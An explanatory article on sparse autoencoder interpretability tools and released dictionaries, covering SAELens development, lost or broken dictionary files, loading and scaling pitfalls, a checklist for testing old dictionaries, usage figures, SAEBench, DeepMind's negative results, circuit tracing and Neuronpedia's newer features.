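Chanin's team added Matryoshka training to the public version of SAELens on 13 October 2025, according to the release notes. Five days later they changed the implementation to match the one in `dictionary_learning`. In the training guide, they now call the method state of the art but warn that very narrow inner groups can make latents blend concepts that often occur together.

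BatchTopK took longer to reach SAELens, about a year. The post *BatchTopK* appeared soon after OpenAI's June 2024 paper. With k = 50, a batch of 4,096 tokens shares 204,800 active latents, so a complicated token can have more than 50. The abstract on the MATS website reports better reconstruction than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and links to the researchers' own code. The SAELens version 6 guide from July 2025 lists no BatchTopK class, but the developers were fixing a bug in one by 8 September.

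SAELens sometimes added other people's weights much faster. A Hugging Face listing shows that Bloom had uploaded a set named after OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries by 1 July 2024, 19 days after OpenAI created its repository.

### Was the duplication wasteful?

At least five codebases now contain a version of the Matryoshka loss, which is essentially one extra sum. Each developer had to write it, test it and decide on details that the equation leaves open, such as whether the larger groups should influence the latents in the smaller ones. The October fix shows that two implementations of the same method differed within days of the second one's release. Separate implementations also make comparisons between papers less reliable, because a difference in results may come from the codebase rather than the method.

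On the other hand, the separate code took little effort to write, and the field's preferences changed quickly. Of the seven architectures in the SAELens training guide, the maintainers recommend three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and label three as legacy, including the Gated SAE, which DeepMind researchers had introduced only in April 2024. If every group had first had to merge its idea into one library, the maintainers would have spent much of their time on methods that users soon abandoned.

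People tend to judge an idea by whether others adopted it, so concluding that the good ideas were eventually absorbed is partly circular. Multi-layer SAEs aren't in the guide, which could mean that they don't help much or that nobody had time to port them.

Porting can also change a method. The seventh architecture in the guide is matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and can take 10 to 100 times as long as an ordinary SAE. The SAELens version adds a decoder bias and a step limit, neither of which is in the original paper. The maintainers document both differences, but users who keep the default settings will train a slightly different SAE from the paper's.

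The separate file formats did more harm than the separate training code. A group that writes its own training loop does most of the extra work itself and gets a tool that suits its experiment. An unusual file format creates almost no extra work for the group, but everyone who later wants the dictionary has to find or write a loader. Groups could have kept their own training code and still saved their dictionaries in a common format. OpenMOSS shows that this is practical, because its library can read SAELens dictionaries and convert its own to the SAELens format. The conversion works only for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, so OpenMOSS's newer designs still require its own code.

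## Which released dictionaries were lost, broken or misread

An unusual file format does little harm as long as the files stay where they are and somebody maintains the code that reads them. The list below covers dictionaries for which one of those conditions failed or is in doubt, plus two whose files load but are easy to misread. None of the listed dictionaries has weights that are confirmed to be permanently lost. Age alone doesn't put a dictionary on the list, since a repository untouched since 2024 may still work.

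| Dictionaries | Released | What happened | Grade | Remedy | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some Gemma Scope 9B residual stream dictionaries | July 2024 | Google DeepMind deleted them around the end of 2024 | withdrawn but recoverable | download an older commit | older commits still in the history |
| Tokenized SAEs for GPT-2 small | 2024 | weights on Google Drive, with a warning that some may not fully work | unconfirmed | the developers' research code | unconfirmed |
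| OpenAI's GPT-2 small set | June 2024 | weights on OpenAI's own cloud storage | no failure found | partial copies on Hugging Face | repository online in March 2025 |
| Apollo's end-to-end SAEs | May 2024 | weights on an experiment-tracking site | no failure found | Apollo's library, or a partial copy | unconfirmed |
| First two Pythia-70M sets | December 2023 | better sets replaced them; some published figures were wrong | no failure found | use the later set | download link unconfirmed |
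| Later Pythia-70M set | 2024 | Neuronpedia has dashboards but no live search | live tools missing, weights intact | run the weights locally | on offer in May 2026 |
| Bloom's GPT-2 small `.pt` files | February 2024 | loading required old code | does not load in current software | reformatted copy | copy in use in July 2026 |
| matt-suncy's `tough-sweep-1_final.pt` | about 2024 | file depends on a class from an inactive package | may not load, unconfirmed | install the old package | file online in 2026 |
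| An SAE for the brain-scan model BrainLM | 2025 or later | PyTorch 2.6 refuses the file by default | does not load by default | two documented workarounds | workarounds on the model card |
| SAELens dictionaries trained with activation scaling | before late July 2024 | weights may lack the scaling factor | may compute the wrong thing | add the factor | affected releases unconfirmed |
| A Gemma Scope 9B dictionary on the chat model | July 2024 | a user measured a much higher L0 than expected | limited, not broken | use the base model | explained by Google |

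### Withdrawn files and uncertain hosts

Around the end of 2024 a contributor called Aric, in *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5*, proposed deleting some of the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries from Google's Hugging Face repository and keeping only those trained at a learning rate (LR) of 0.00007. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. The deletions affected the "feature splitting suite", a series of dictionaries of different widths for the same place in the model. Researchers use these to study how one latent in a narrow dictionary splits into several more specific ones in a wider dictionary. If the learning rate varies along with the width, they can't tell which caused a difference, which is probably why the team wanted a single rate.

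Aric had already opened and closed a smaller request, *Delete layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_427*, which covered one dictionary. The larger request removed files and also added the sparsity settings for the residual stream dictionaries.

The reviewer, apparently Arthur Conmy, suggested that SAELens show an informative error to anyone who requested a deleted dictionary. The error would include the hash (identifying code) of an older commit (saved version) of the repository that still had the files. Aric considered this a separate matter, since the deleted dictionaries were "not meant to be released in the first place". The reviewer replied that some people might be using them anyway and would be confused by the errors. He then realised that those people might not update SAELens and so would never see the new message, and he merged the deletion. Aric expected the impact to be very small but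 agreed that a better error would be nice to have. It is unconfirmed whether anyone added one.

The files are still recoverable because Hugging Face keeps old versions. ArthurConmyGDM deleted the layer 12 files in commit f9b6898, and the previous commit is b87be70. A user can pass b87be70 as the `revision` to Hugging Face's download function and get the folder as it was. For layer 20 of Google's *gemma-scope-9b-pt-res*, the deletion commit changed the folders for six widths, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, but not the million-latent folder. Some of those six may only have gained settings, so a reader can't tell from the listing how many dictionaries the team deleted.

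Where published results cite one of these dictionaries only by its folder name, readers can no longer find it. A commit hash would have avoided this, but the owner of a Hugging Face repository can squash its history, which removes the old commits. It is therefore safer for people who depend on a withdrawn dictionary to keep their own copy.

Tokenized SAEs add a learned vector for the current token to the reconstruction, so the latents don't have to use capacity to encode which token it is. In 2024 a researcher who could find only the model definitions asked the developers for weights, and they linked to a Google Drive folder containing most of their runs. They warned that the naming scheme was odd, some files were old and might not fully work, and the dictionaries were proofs of concept and probably undertrained. They recommended one folder, which held dictionaries of 12,288 latents for layers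 5 to 11 of GPT-2 small.

There is no evidence that the folder has disappeared, but if it did, there would be no public commit history to go back to. The naming scheme is also a hazard. A "t" at the end of a name marks the runs that have a table of token vectors, but generic TopK code could probably read the two main matrices from such a file and ignore the table. The reconstruction would then lack the table's contribution.

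OpenAI keeps its GPT-2 dictionary weights on Azure cloud storage. The sample code in OpenAI's README gets each file's address from the company's Python package and reads the file with a library for cloud storage. This works only while OpenAI keeps the storage public, and there is no sign that it has stopped. Bloom also put copies of some of the dictionaries on Hugging Face. The jbloom repository *GPT2-Small-OAI-v5-128k-attn-out-SAEs* has the wider attention-output dictionaries, and *GPT2 Small OAI v5 32k resid post SAEs* has the narrower ones for the residual stream after each layer. These cover two of the ten combinations of site and width that OpenAI released. Copies of the others may exist, but anyone who relies on them would need to check.

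According to the PyPI page for *e2e sae*, Apollo Research hosts all the dictionaries from its end-to-end paper on Weights & Biases, a service that researchers mainly use to record training runs, and Apollo's own library can load them. In 2024, Bloom's Hugging Face profile listed a repository with "Apollo" in its name, which probably held copies of some of these dictionaries.

The first Pythia dictionaries are a milder case. In *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, Marks and Mueller (2023) released two sets for the MLP outputs of Pythia-70m-deduped, one with 8,192 latents per dictionary and one with 32,768, and called them "decent, but not amazing". The sparsity penalty seems to have been too strong in the wider set, where only 12% to 23% of the latents in each layer were alive. The later layers of the narrower set had the opposite problem, with many latents firing very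 often. When Marks removed the 2,041 most frequent latents from the layer 3 dictionary, its L0 fell from 175 to just under 40, while the share of the model's loss it recovered fell only from 90% to 78%.

Marks and Mueller later added a note that better dictionaries were available and that the reconstruction errors in their original tables were wrong. The correct values were much lower. Anyone who tested the files against the original tables would have found a large mismatch even though the weights were fine.

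A copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms still links to those two sets on the Bau Lab's website, but it is unconfirmed whether the link works. The later set is safer because in May 2026 the README on PyPI's *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations* still offered an automatic download from Hugging Face. canrager's *lm_sae* also has a 2.37 GB archive of the Pythia dictionaries, which may be the same file the automatic download fetches. The configuration on Neuronpedia's *1-RES-SM* points to a processed version under Curt Tigges's account. In May 2026 Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoders for Pythia-70M-Deduped* still had the dashboards but no live search for them, so users had to run the weights themselves to try a new sentence.

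### Files that need vanished code

Many older dictionaries are saved as pickles, Python's built-in format for storing objects, which PyTorch uses in its `.pt` files. If an object belongs to a class that a researcher wrote, the pickle records the object's data and the name of the class, but not the code that defines it. When someone opens the file, Python looks up that name in the installed software. If a developer has since renamed or deleted the module that contained the class, loading fails with an error, even though the weights are still in the file.

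Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries originally depended on loading code that later moved. In February 2024, the instructions in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* imported a loader from a module called `sae_training`. In the README for the first SAELens package, PyPI's *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, the same loader came from `sae_lens`. Two days after that package came out, Bloom uploaded the weights again in a new repository, *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, with a commit message saying that "loading won't require old code".

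The new folder for each layer contains three files. One holds the weights in safetensors, a format that stores named arrays and no Python classes, so any program that reads safetensors can now open the weights without SAELens. A 1.27 kB text file holds the settings, and the third file holds one sparsity value for each latent. In July 2026 Neuronpedia still used this repository for its configuration page.

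The rescue was easy partly because Bloom did it early, while he still had the old code and knew what the settings meant. Someone who finds a similar file today can either install the old software, load the object and save its arrays in a plain format, or write an empty class with the name the pickle expects, so that Python has somewhere to put the data. The empty class recovers the arrays but not the original calculations, so the user has to work out the equations from a paper or the old repository.

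Hugging Face scans pickles and lists the names they import, so a user can often spot this problem before downloading. The listing for matt-suncy's `tough-sweep-1_final.pt` includes a name that begins with `sparse_autoencoder.aut`, which probably refers to AI Safety Foundation's `sparse_autoencoder` package, inactive since 2024. OpenAI's package uses the same import name, but installing it would not provide the class that the file needs. Whether the file fails in practice is unconfirmed, since the old package may still install.

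The file `ae.pt` in jacobcd52's *sae_test* is also a pickle, but its four imports all come from PyTorch or Python's standard library, so it should open without any SAE package. But its settings file is only 99 bytes long, which leaves little room for details such as the dataset, context length and scaling.

### PyTorch 2.6

In January 2025, PyTorch 2.6 added another obstacle by changing the default behavior of its loading function, `torch.load`. By default, the function had followed any instructions in a pickle, including instructions to run harmful code. To show that the danger was real, PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* mentioned an attack on a large computing cluster by an intern at ByteDance. `torch.load` now defaults to `weights_only=True`, which accepts arrays and a short list of simple types and refuses most other things. PyTorch had warned users about the change since version 2.4, and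 the 2.6 release announcement described it as compatibility-breaking.

A dictionary saved as a custom object therefore fails to load by default, even when the user has the right class installed. A `.pt` file that contains only PyTorch arrays should still load.

One confirmed example comes from outside language models. The Hugging Face model card *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations* describes an SAE with 4,096 latents, trained on activations from a model of brain scans. The file stores the average activation as a NumPy array, and the default loading call in PyTorch 2.6 or later fails on it with an `UnpicklingError`. According to the card, users can either set `weights_only=False`, which removes PyTorch's protection against unsafe files and is sensible only for a file they trust, or keep the protection and explicitly allow the few NumPy types the file needs.

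The developers could have avoided the problem by saving the average as a PyTorch array. They were right to include it, because users must subtract it from each activation and then divide by a stored scale. The file also contains the fixed threshold that replaces BatchTopK's batch-dependent cut-off. Extracting only the two weight matrices would avoid the loading error but produce wrong results.

### Missing activation scaling

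SAELens once left scaling to the user. According to the change log republished by Safety, this changed in mid-2024 with version 3.12.4, when the training code began building the estimated scaling factor into the weights at the end of a run. The same change let the library read precomputed factors from its registry and apply them to dictionaries that lacked one. Around the end of that year, according to the same log, the developers also started saving the factor with checkpoints, the intermediate copies written during training. A dictionary trained with scaling before these changes, or taken from an early checkpoint, may therefore lack its factor. The log doesn't list any public release that went wrong for this reason.

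The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a group trains a ReLU SAE on GPT-2 small at a layer where activations have an average length of 100. To bring the average length down to √768, or about 27.7, the group multiplies every activation by s = 0.277. On one token, a latent's encoder weights turn the scaled activation into a pre-activation of 0.4. The latent's bias is −0.5 and the centring vector is zero, so the latent stays off:

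ReLU(0.4 − 0.5) = 0

Another user loads the file without the factor. The input is now 1/0.277, or about 3.6, times as large, so the encoder weights produce 1.44. The bias is still −0.5:

ReLU(1.44 − 0.5) = 0.94

The latent fires on a token that it should ignore, and the user sees no error message.

The mistake may not be obvious from the reconstruction either. Apart from the effect of its biases, a ReLU SAE's output scales with its input, so an input 3.6 times as long produces an output about 3.6 times as long. The output can therefore look roughly right for the unscaled activation, even though too many latents contributed to it. L0 is usually a better warning sign.

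The permanent fix is to build s into the weights:

W_enc′ = s W_enc

W_dec′ = W_dec / s

b_dec′ = b_dec / s

The encoder bias stays the same. The new encoder gives the same output for a raw activation as the old encoder gave for the scaled version, and the new decoder reconstructs the activation at its original scale.

Applying the scaling twice is also a mistake. In the example, a latent that should receive 0.6 and fire at 0.1 would receive only 0.17 and stay off. SAELens deletes the stored factor after building it in, presumably to prevent this. The training code in `dictionary_learning` rescales the weights before saving them, so a user who adds the scaling by hand would make the dictionary worse.

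Hugging Face's *olmo 3 7b think saes* describes a release with both raw and layernorm variants, which expect differently normalised inputs. The identifiers of the recommended dictionaries end in "raw", so users who read them can tell which variant they have.

### Wrong attention vectors and changed model code

An attention layer has several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens. TransformerLens stores the heads' outputs at `hook_z`, before a final matrix mixes them, and the mixed result at `hook_attn_out`. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 12 heads that output 64 numbers each, so their joined outputs form a vector of 768 numbers, the same length as the mixed result. A dictionary trained on one vector will therefore run on the other without an error, but its directions will be meaningless.

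This is a realistic mistake because both kinds of dictionary exist for GPT-2 small. Kissane and Krzyzanowski trained theirs on `hook_z`, while OpenAI's `resid_delta_attn` dictionaries use `hook_attn_out`. In Gemma 2 2B, the same mistake stops the program at once because the joined heads have 2,048 numbers and the mixed result has 2,304.

Even at the right hook point, TransformerLens keeps the attention heads' outputs separate, so the software has to join them before the SAE can read them. The SAELens developers may have meant this when they wrote in a commit for version 3.14.0 that they now handled "hook z weirdness better". They had also fixed the location of an SAE's hook in an earlier version. They didn't report in either commit message that anyone had published wrong results because of these problems, so any damage is unconfirmed.

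Changes in the code that runs the language model can have the same effect. TransformerLens has a re-centring option that averages the 768 numbers in each residual stream activation and subtracts that average from each of them. OpenAI's sample code turns the option off. The setting probably matters little for OpenAI's residual stream dictionaries, because Gao and colleagues subtract the same average before encoding. A plain ReLU dictionary doesn't subtract it, so the setting can change its results.

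OpenAI's normalisation creates a separate risk for people who convert the files. Its `encode` function returns the latents along with the information that `decode` needs to restore the activation's original average and length. Someone who copied only the matrices into a generic SAE would lose both the normalisation and its reversal.

Running a dictionary on a different version of the language model has a milder effect. In *The L0 of the SAE does not quite match* (ShayanShamsi), a user learning interpretability loaded a Gemma Scope dictionary with a published L0 of 68 and ran it on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. On the first of 83 tokens, 5,245 latents were active, and on the other 82 the average was 105. A reply from Google said this was expected because the chat model's activation vectors are generally longer, so more latents fire.

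The user's measurement also shows how easy it is to get L0 wrong. Including the first token raises the average from 105 to 167. The true figure was probably higher, because the code counted only latents with a strength above 1, while L0 normally counts all those above zero. These results don't show that the dictionary was broken, since the Gemma Scope team had not trained it on the chat model or on start-of-text tokens.

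### A short test for an old dictionary

Loading a dictionary successfully is very weak evidence that it works. The developers of the OLMo 3 dictionaries also reported that the exported arrays matched the training checkpoint exactly, which is strong evidence that the conversion was faithful. They ran 256 real activations through one dictionary and got finite reconstructions, but this is a much weaker check because a dictionary with the wrong scaling would also pass it.

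Someone who did not train the dictionary can test it in four steps:

1. Pin the revision. Download the files from a specific commit, and write down its hash along with the versions of SAELens, PyTorch and the library that runs the language model. If the current version has no such folder, look through the repository's history before concluding that the files are lost.

2. Load the dictionary and print its settings. Compare the model, hook point, activation function, scaling and context length with the group's paper or model card. If the file is a pickle, check its imports first, and keep PyTorch's protection on unless you trust the source.

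3. Measure L0 and explained variance on the same kind of text that the group used, with the same context length and handling of special tokens. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

   EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Bloom's layer 8 dictionary has a published L0 of 65.47 and explained variance of 92.57%, measured on OpenWebText passages of 128 tokens. Both values are needed to check the dictionary, because L0 can match when the reconstruction is poor. When Marks tested Bloom's layer 7 dictionary on longer passages, he got an L0 of 59.2, close to the published 57.29. But the explained variance was 86% and the model's loss was 4.38, compared with the 93% and 3.45 Bloom had reported.

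Scores that compare the loss an SAE adds with the loss added by deleting the activation altogether can hide problems. For one Gemma Scope 9B dictionary, Neuronpedia lists a loss of 2.80 without the SAE, 2.83 with it and 12.44 with the activation deleted. The resulting score is 9.61/9.64, which rounds to 1.00. A dictionary that raised the loss five times as much would still score 0.98. A problem would be much easier to notice in the explained variance, which the same page lists as 0.79.

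4. Compare top activations for a handful of latents. Run the passages from their dashboards through the dictionary and check that the same tokens activate each latent at about the same strength. Choose latents that have passages to compare. A 2025 copy of Neuronpedia's page for latent 217 in Bloom's first dictionary has two labels about data access but lists "No Known Activations", although the density it gives implies about 31 active tokens in the sample. If L0 is too high and the latents fire on the right tokens at the wrong strength, check the scaling first. If they fire on unrelated tokens, check the hook point and the model.

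## 2025 to November 2026: what research came to use the shared tools for

Most people who install SAELens probably want to load a dictionary that someone else trained. The maintainers expected this when they released version 6 in July 2025, and several papers from 2026 fit the pattern. The public usage figures can't confirm it, because people install the same package for loading and for training.

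### Downloads, dependent packages and uploads

| Measure | Dated figures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of `sae-lens` from PyPI | 2,577 a month in June 2024; about 16,800 a month in April 2025; 18,241 a week in May 2026 | how many people were behind them |
| Published packages that depend on it | 2 in June 2024; 2 in April 2025 | research code that nobody turned into a package |
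| GitHub stars | 484 in December 2024; 1,220 in February 2026 | whether anyone ran the code |

The monthly download figures come from a June 2024 copy of Ecosyste.ms and its later listing, *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*. The weekly figure comes from DepScope, another package tracker. If that week was typical, people and machines were downloading SAELens about 79,000 times a month, roughly 30 times as often as in June 2024.

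Use has almost certainly grown, but probably not by that much. A copy of the Python packaging guide, *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, calls download counts "highly inaccurate". Python's installer keeps files it has already downloaded, which lowers the count. Automated tests raise it, since each run on a fresh machine may download the package again. Servers that mirror the whole index also raise it by downloading every new version. SAELens went from 132 versions to 239 between the last two figures, about two new versions a week. Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens, so some of the downloads are Decode's own.

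Comparing packages is even less reliable. The April 2025 listing gave `dictionary_learning` only 194 downloads a month, but the package was two months old, and researchers had been copying the code from GitHub since 2023. The listing's star counts were out of date, with 313 for SAELens, although Snyk had counted 484 four months earlier.

Hugging Face groups dictionaries uploaded through SAELens under a `saelens` tag, according to Bloom and Chanin. The tag helps people find dictionaries, but the number of tagged repositories is a poor measure of use, since some may never have been loaded.

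### Papers that start from released dictionaries

Papers are better evidence of what people do with the tools. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses SAEs from Neuronpedia for six models, including Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. It uses the decoder directions from the weight files and each latent's top tokens and label. All of this was already public, so comparing several models didn't require training a dictionary or generating new dashboards. The causal experiments also use BatchTopK SAEs that other researchers had trained on two of the same models, which made it possible to compare activation functions on the same model.

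The labels themselves have become a subject of research. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests them across languages, scripts and rewordings. The researchers used public models, SAEs and labels to audit "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". They ran one dictionary for every layer of Gemma 3 27B, repeated the main analyses on the 1B and 12B models, and checked the pattern on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope. A single academic group would have struggled to train all those dictionaries for one paper.

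Shared loaders also prevent some mistakes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains SAEs using a plain ReLU encoder, which is fine as background, but the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries it uses have JumpReLU encoders. The standard loader applies the JumpReLU thresholds automatically.

Loaders can't supply information that a dictionary's developers left out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the effect of a few activations that are far larger than the rest. For eleven Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, it lists L0 values within 11% of those in Google's folder names, which suggests that the old files still work as released. Qwen Scope was harder to test because its developers had removed very large activations from the training data without stating the exact cut-off. The researchers had to try cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length.

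These papers show that people load released dictionaries for serious work, but not what share of SAE research uses them. Researchers who train their own SAEs may also use SAELens.

### SAEBench and its 200 dictionaries

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues published *SAEBench* in March 2025, drawing on code and people from several of the separate projects. They compared more than 200 SAEs, covering ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs and a ReLU variant that changes its penalty during training. They adapted the training code from `dictionary_learning`. Johnny Lin built the results browser on Neuronpedia, and Bloom, Chanin and Curt Tigges worked on the tests or the infrastructure.

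The team used eight kinds of test:

- Core metrics cover L0, reconstruction error and the effect on the model's predictions.
- Sparse probing checks whether a few latents are enough to classify a text, for example by topic.
- Automated interpretation checks whether a language model can use a latent's label to predict where it activates.
- Feature absorption measures how often specific latents keep general ones from activating.
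- Unlearning tries to remove one area of knowledge from the model without damaging others.
- Spurious correlation removal tries to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when it should identify a profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation checks whether turning off the latents for one category affects only that category.
- RAVEL checks whether a user can change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, while leaving its other attributes alone.

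The main result was that better scores on the usual training measures didn't reliably lead to better scores on the other tests. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at balancing sparsity with reconstruction, so a group that looked only at L0 and reconstruction error would have rejected them. But they were much better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

SAEBench trained its SAEs in one codebase, which made its comparison between architectures more reliable. The finished SAEs also shared an interface, so the team could write each test once and run it on all of them. SAEBench did this without merging `dictionary_learning` into SAELens.

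Its tests still lacked a full answer key, because nobody knows all the directions a real language model uses. Chanin's later SynthSAEBench avoids this problem by generating activations from about 16,000 artificial features, so the correct directions are known. By April 2026 it had results for five architectures. An SAE could still do well on artificial data and badly on a real model, so SynthSAEBench can't replace tests on real models.

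### DeepMind's negative results

Later in March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was lowering the priority of basic SAE research. Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave their reasons in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples.

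The simplest detector was a linear probe, which learns one weight for each number in an activation x:

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

The sigmoid function turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The alternative used the strengths f of only k latents, from a chosen set S:

p = sigmoid(Σ_{i∈S} wᵢfᵢ + b)

The SAE computes f from x, so the second detector has no information that the first lacks. Researchers hoped it would generalise better. If a latent really represents harmful intent, a detector based on it should still work when the wording changes, whereas an ordinary probe might rely on accidental details of the training examples.

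The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent couldn't fit the training examples well. With about 20 latents, the detector did well on prompts similar to the training examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. SAEs adapted to chat data closed about half the gap.

DeepMind's team still found SAEs helpful for noticing problems in datasets and said it would keep them as one of its tools, but it thought the field had invested too much in them. Smith had expressed a related doubt in August 2024, in a post listed on LessWrong as "The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong".

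This is good evidence against using SAEs to detect something for which labelled examples already exist. It is weaker evidence against using them to find things nobody thought to look for. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues made this distinction in a June 2025 reply, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. To train an ordinary probe, someone must first name the concept and collect examples. A dictionary can suggest concepts, although someone then has to check that they are real and useful.

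A similar dispute about steering was still going on in June 2026. AxBench, a benchmark from Stanford researchers, found in January 2025 that simple baselines beat SAEs at making a model write about a chosen concept, and that prompting beat every other method. A later paper replied to AxBench under the title *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. Christopher Potts, an adviser to the AxBench team, responded to both sides with a rap, described in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026).

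### Circuit tracing gives dictionaries another use

In May 2025 Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, then in Anthropic's fellowship programme, released `circuit-tracer`, software for investigating how a model reaches a particular answer. It mainly uses transcoders, which replace the model's MLP layers so that users can trace how one latent influences another.

The software first runs the model on a prompt and records which latents are active. It then holds the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, so that the remaining paths between latents are linear. The direct effect of latent s on a later latent t is:

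A(s → t) = f_s (d_s · J e_t)

Here f_s is the strength of latent s, d_s is its decoder direction, and e_t is the encoder direction of latent t. J is the matrix describing how the fixed parts of the model connect the two places. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are latents, input tokens and possible output tokens, and whose links are the direct effects between them. The software removes the weakest parts because a full graph would be far too large to read. Neuronpedia then displays the graph, with a dashboard for each latent.

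*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Suppressing the "capital" latents changes the answer to Texas, and suppressing the "Texas" latents changes it to Albany, the capital of New York. Adding a California latent changes it to Sacramento. These interventions cover only one short prompt, but they are better evidence than the graph alone, because the graph depends on how well the transcoders imitate the model.

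Anthropic, DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint post on this work in August 2025. Four teams had split the development and testing of eleven kinds of transcoder, which Lin thought would have taken a single team longer. The groups did not put all their training code in one place, and EleutherAI wrote another training library, `clt-training`, for cross-layer transcoders on machines with limited GPU memory.

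At first, the hosted version accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens for Qwen3 4B and did not offer steering for that model. Version 0.3.1 of `circuit-tracer` extended the tool to any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library, provided someone writes a short mapping of the model's parts. Hanna later worked with Zheng Zhao to add support for TopK transcoders from a Meta team.

Graphs that hold attention fixed show which earlier token an attention head used, but not why. OpenMOSS's graphs for Qwen3 1.7B add latents from Lorsa, its sparse replacement for attention, and show which pairs of latents made one position attend to another. Each graph therefore links to two sets of dashboards, and Neuronpedia has to host both for users to understand the graph.

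### Gemma Scope 2 and the cost of full coverage

DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after lowering the priority of SAE research, though the team had said it would keep using SAEs. The new set is much larger than the first Gemma Scope and includes SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Callum McDougall, who had written `sae_vis`, was first author on its technical paper.

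Neuronpedia planned to publish dashboards for more than 64 million latents across ten models (base and chat versions in five sizes), more than the roughly 60 million items in its entire March 2025 data release. On 28 January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the weights had been finished before the dashboards and labels. They expected to finish the rest by 14 February and promised an update in the next post. That post, published on 21 April, had no such update, but by May Neuronpedia had labelled dashboards for at least one dictionary on the 27B chat model.

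One of these dashboards, for a latent labeled "the concept of drift", shows why the work took so long. Its sample is 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, from two collections of chat conversations. That is about 122 million tokens, almost 40 times the sample for OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, so the page is much better evidence about rare latents. Neuronpedia also used chat text for a chat model this time, which makes the examples more relevant to how people use the model.

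Other companies began to release sets on a similar scale. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's set has 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen models, with a dictionary for every layer. Six of those models account for 464 dictionaries. Neuronpedia hosts only one middle layer for each of three models, and Chanin added SAELens support.

Most of the other recent SAEs on the site also cover a single layer. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 new dictionaries, one for each of 14 models from the Gemma 4, OLMo 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Six are Matryoshka SAEs, five are BatchTopK, and three come from Qwen Scope. A dictionary for one middle layer is enough for many experiments on single concepts, but researchers can't use it to follow a concept through the whole model, which Bloom's twelve GPT-2 dictionaries let them do.

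### Neuronpedia adds tools that don't need a dictionary

Most of Neuronpedia's main new features in 2026 were not SAEs. In January it added a demonstration of the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations that researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had used to keep Llama 70B close to its usual assistant character. Users could compare the ordinary model with a version whose activations the software kept within limits along that direction. This method needs only one direction, whereas an SAE learns thousands.

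Natural language autoencoders followed in May. They are pairs of language models. The first writes a description of an activation in English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description:

activation → English text → reconstructed activation

An SAE works similarly, but its middle step is a list of active latents, and someone has to work out what each one means. The new method's middle step is already readable, but Lin and Chanin (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that these models can confabulate, producing wrong explanations. Free users could request 120 explanations an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens.

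Lin and Chanin also found that the first model could sometimes label an SAE latent if they gave it the latent's direction instead of an activation. This could be cheaper than having a large commercial model read dozens of passages. They didn't know why it worked and told readers to treat it with "a massive block of salt".

They also tried using the models to score existing labels. Turning a label into an activation and comparing it with the latent's direction almost always gave a very bad score. They got better results by writing a second description from the latent's direction and measuring how similar it was to the label. But two descriptions can agree and both be wrong. Lin's 2023 scoring method had faults, but it did compare predictions with the latent's real activity.

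In June the site added pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, using a tool developed at Anthropic and described in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). Each page shows which earlier tokens a head attends to and gives statistics that help users find heads of a particular type. No one has to train a dictionary for this, because the heads are already part of the model.

In June, Lin and Chanin wrote that Qwen 3.5 0.8B has 192 heads, eight in each of its 24 layers. A month later they explained that Qwen 3.5 models have full attention only in every fourth layer, and that the site had numbered the layers incorrectly. With six full-attention layers, the total should be 48. Links saved by layer number before the correction may now lead to a different head, or to none.

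The Jacobian lens came out in early July and supported 12 models within a week. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another. Researchers fit a lens to each model and use it to see which words the model represents internally but hasn't written. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives an example in which a Qwen model has to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spiders" ranks first in the lens before the model answers. Lin and Chanin offered ready-made lenses for 36 models. Like an SAE, a lens is specific to its model, but its output is words, so researchers don't need to label each latent.

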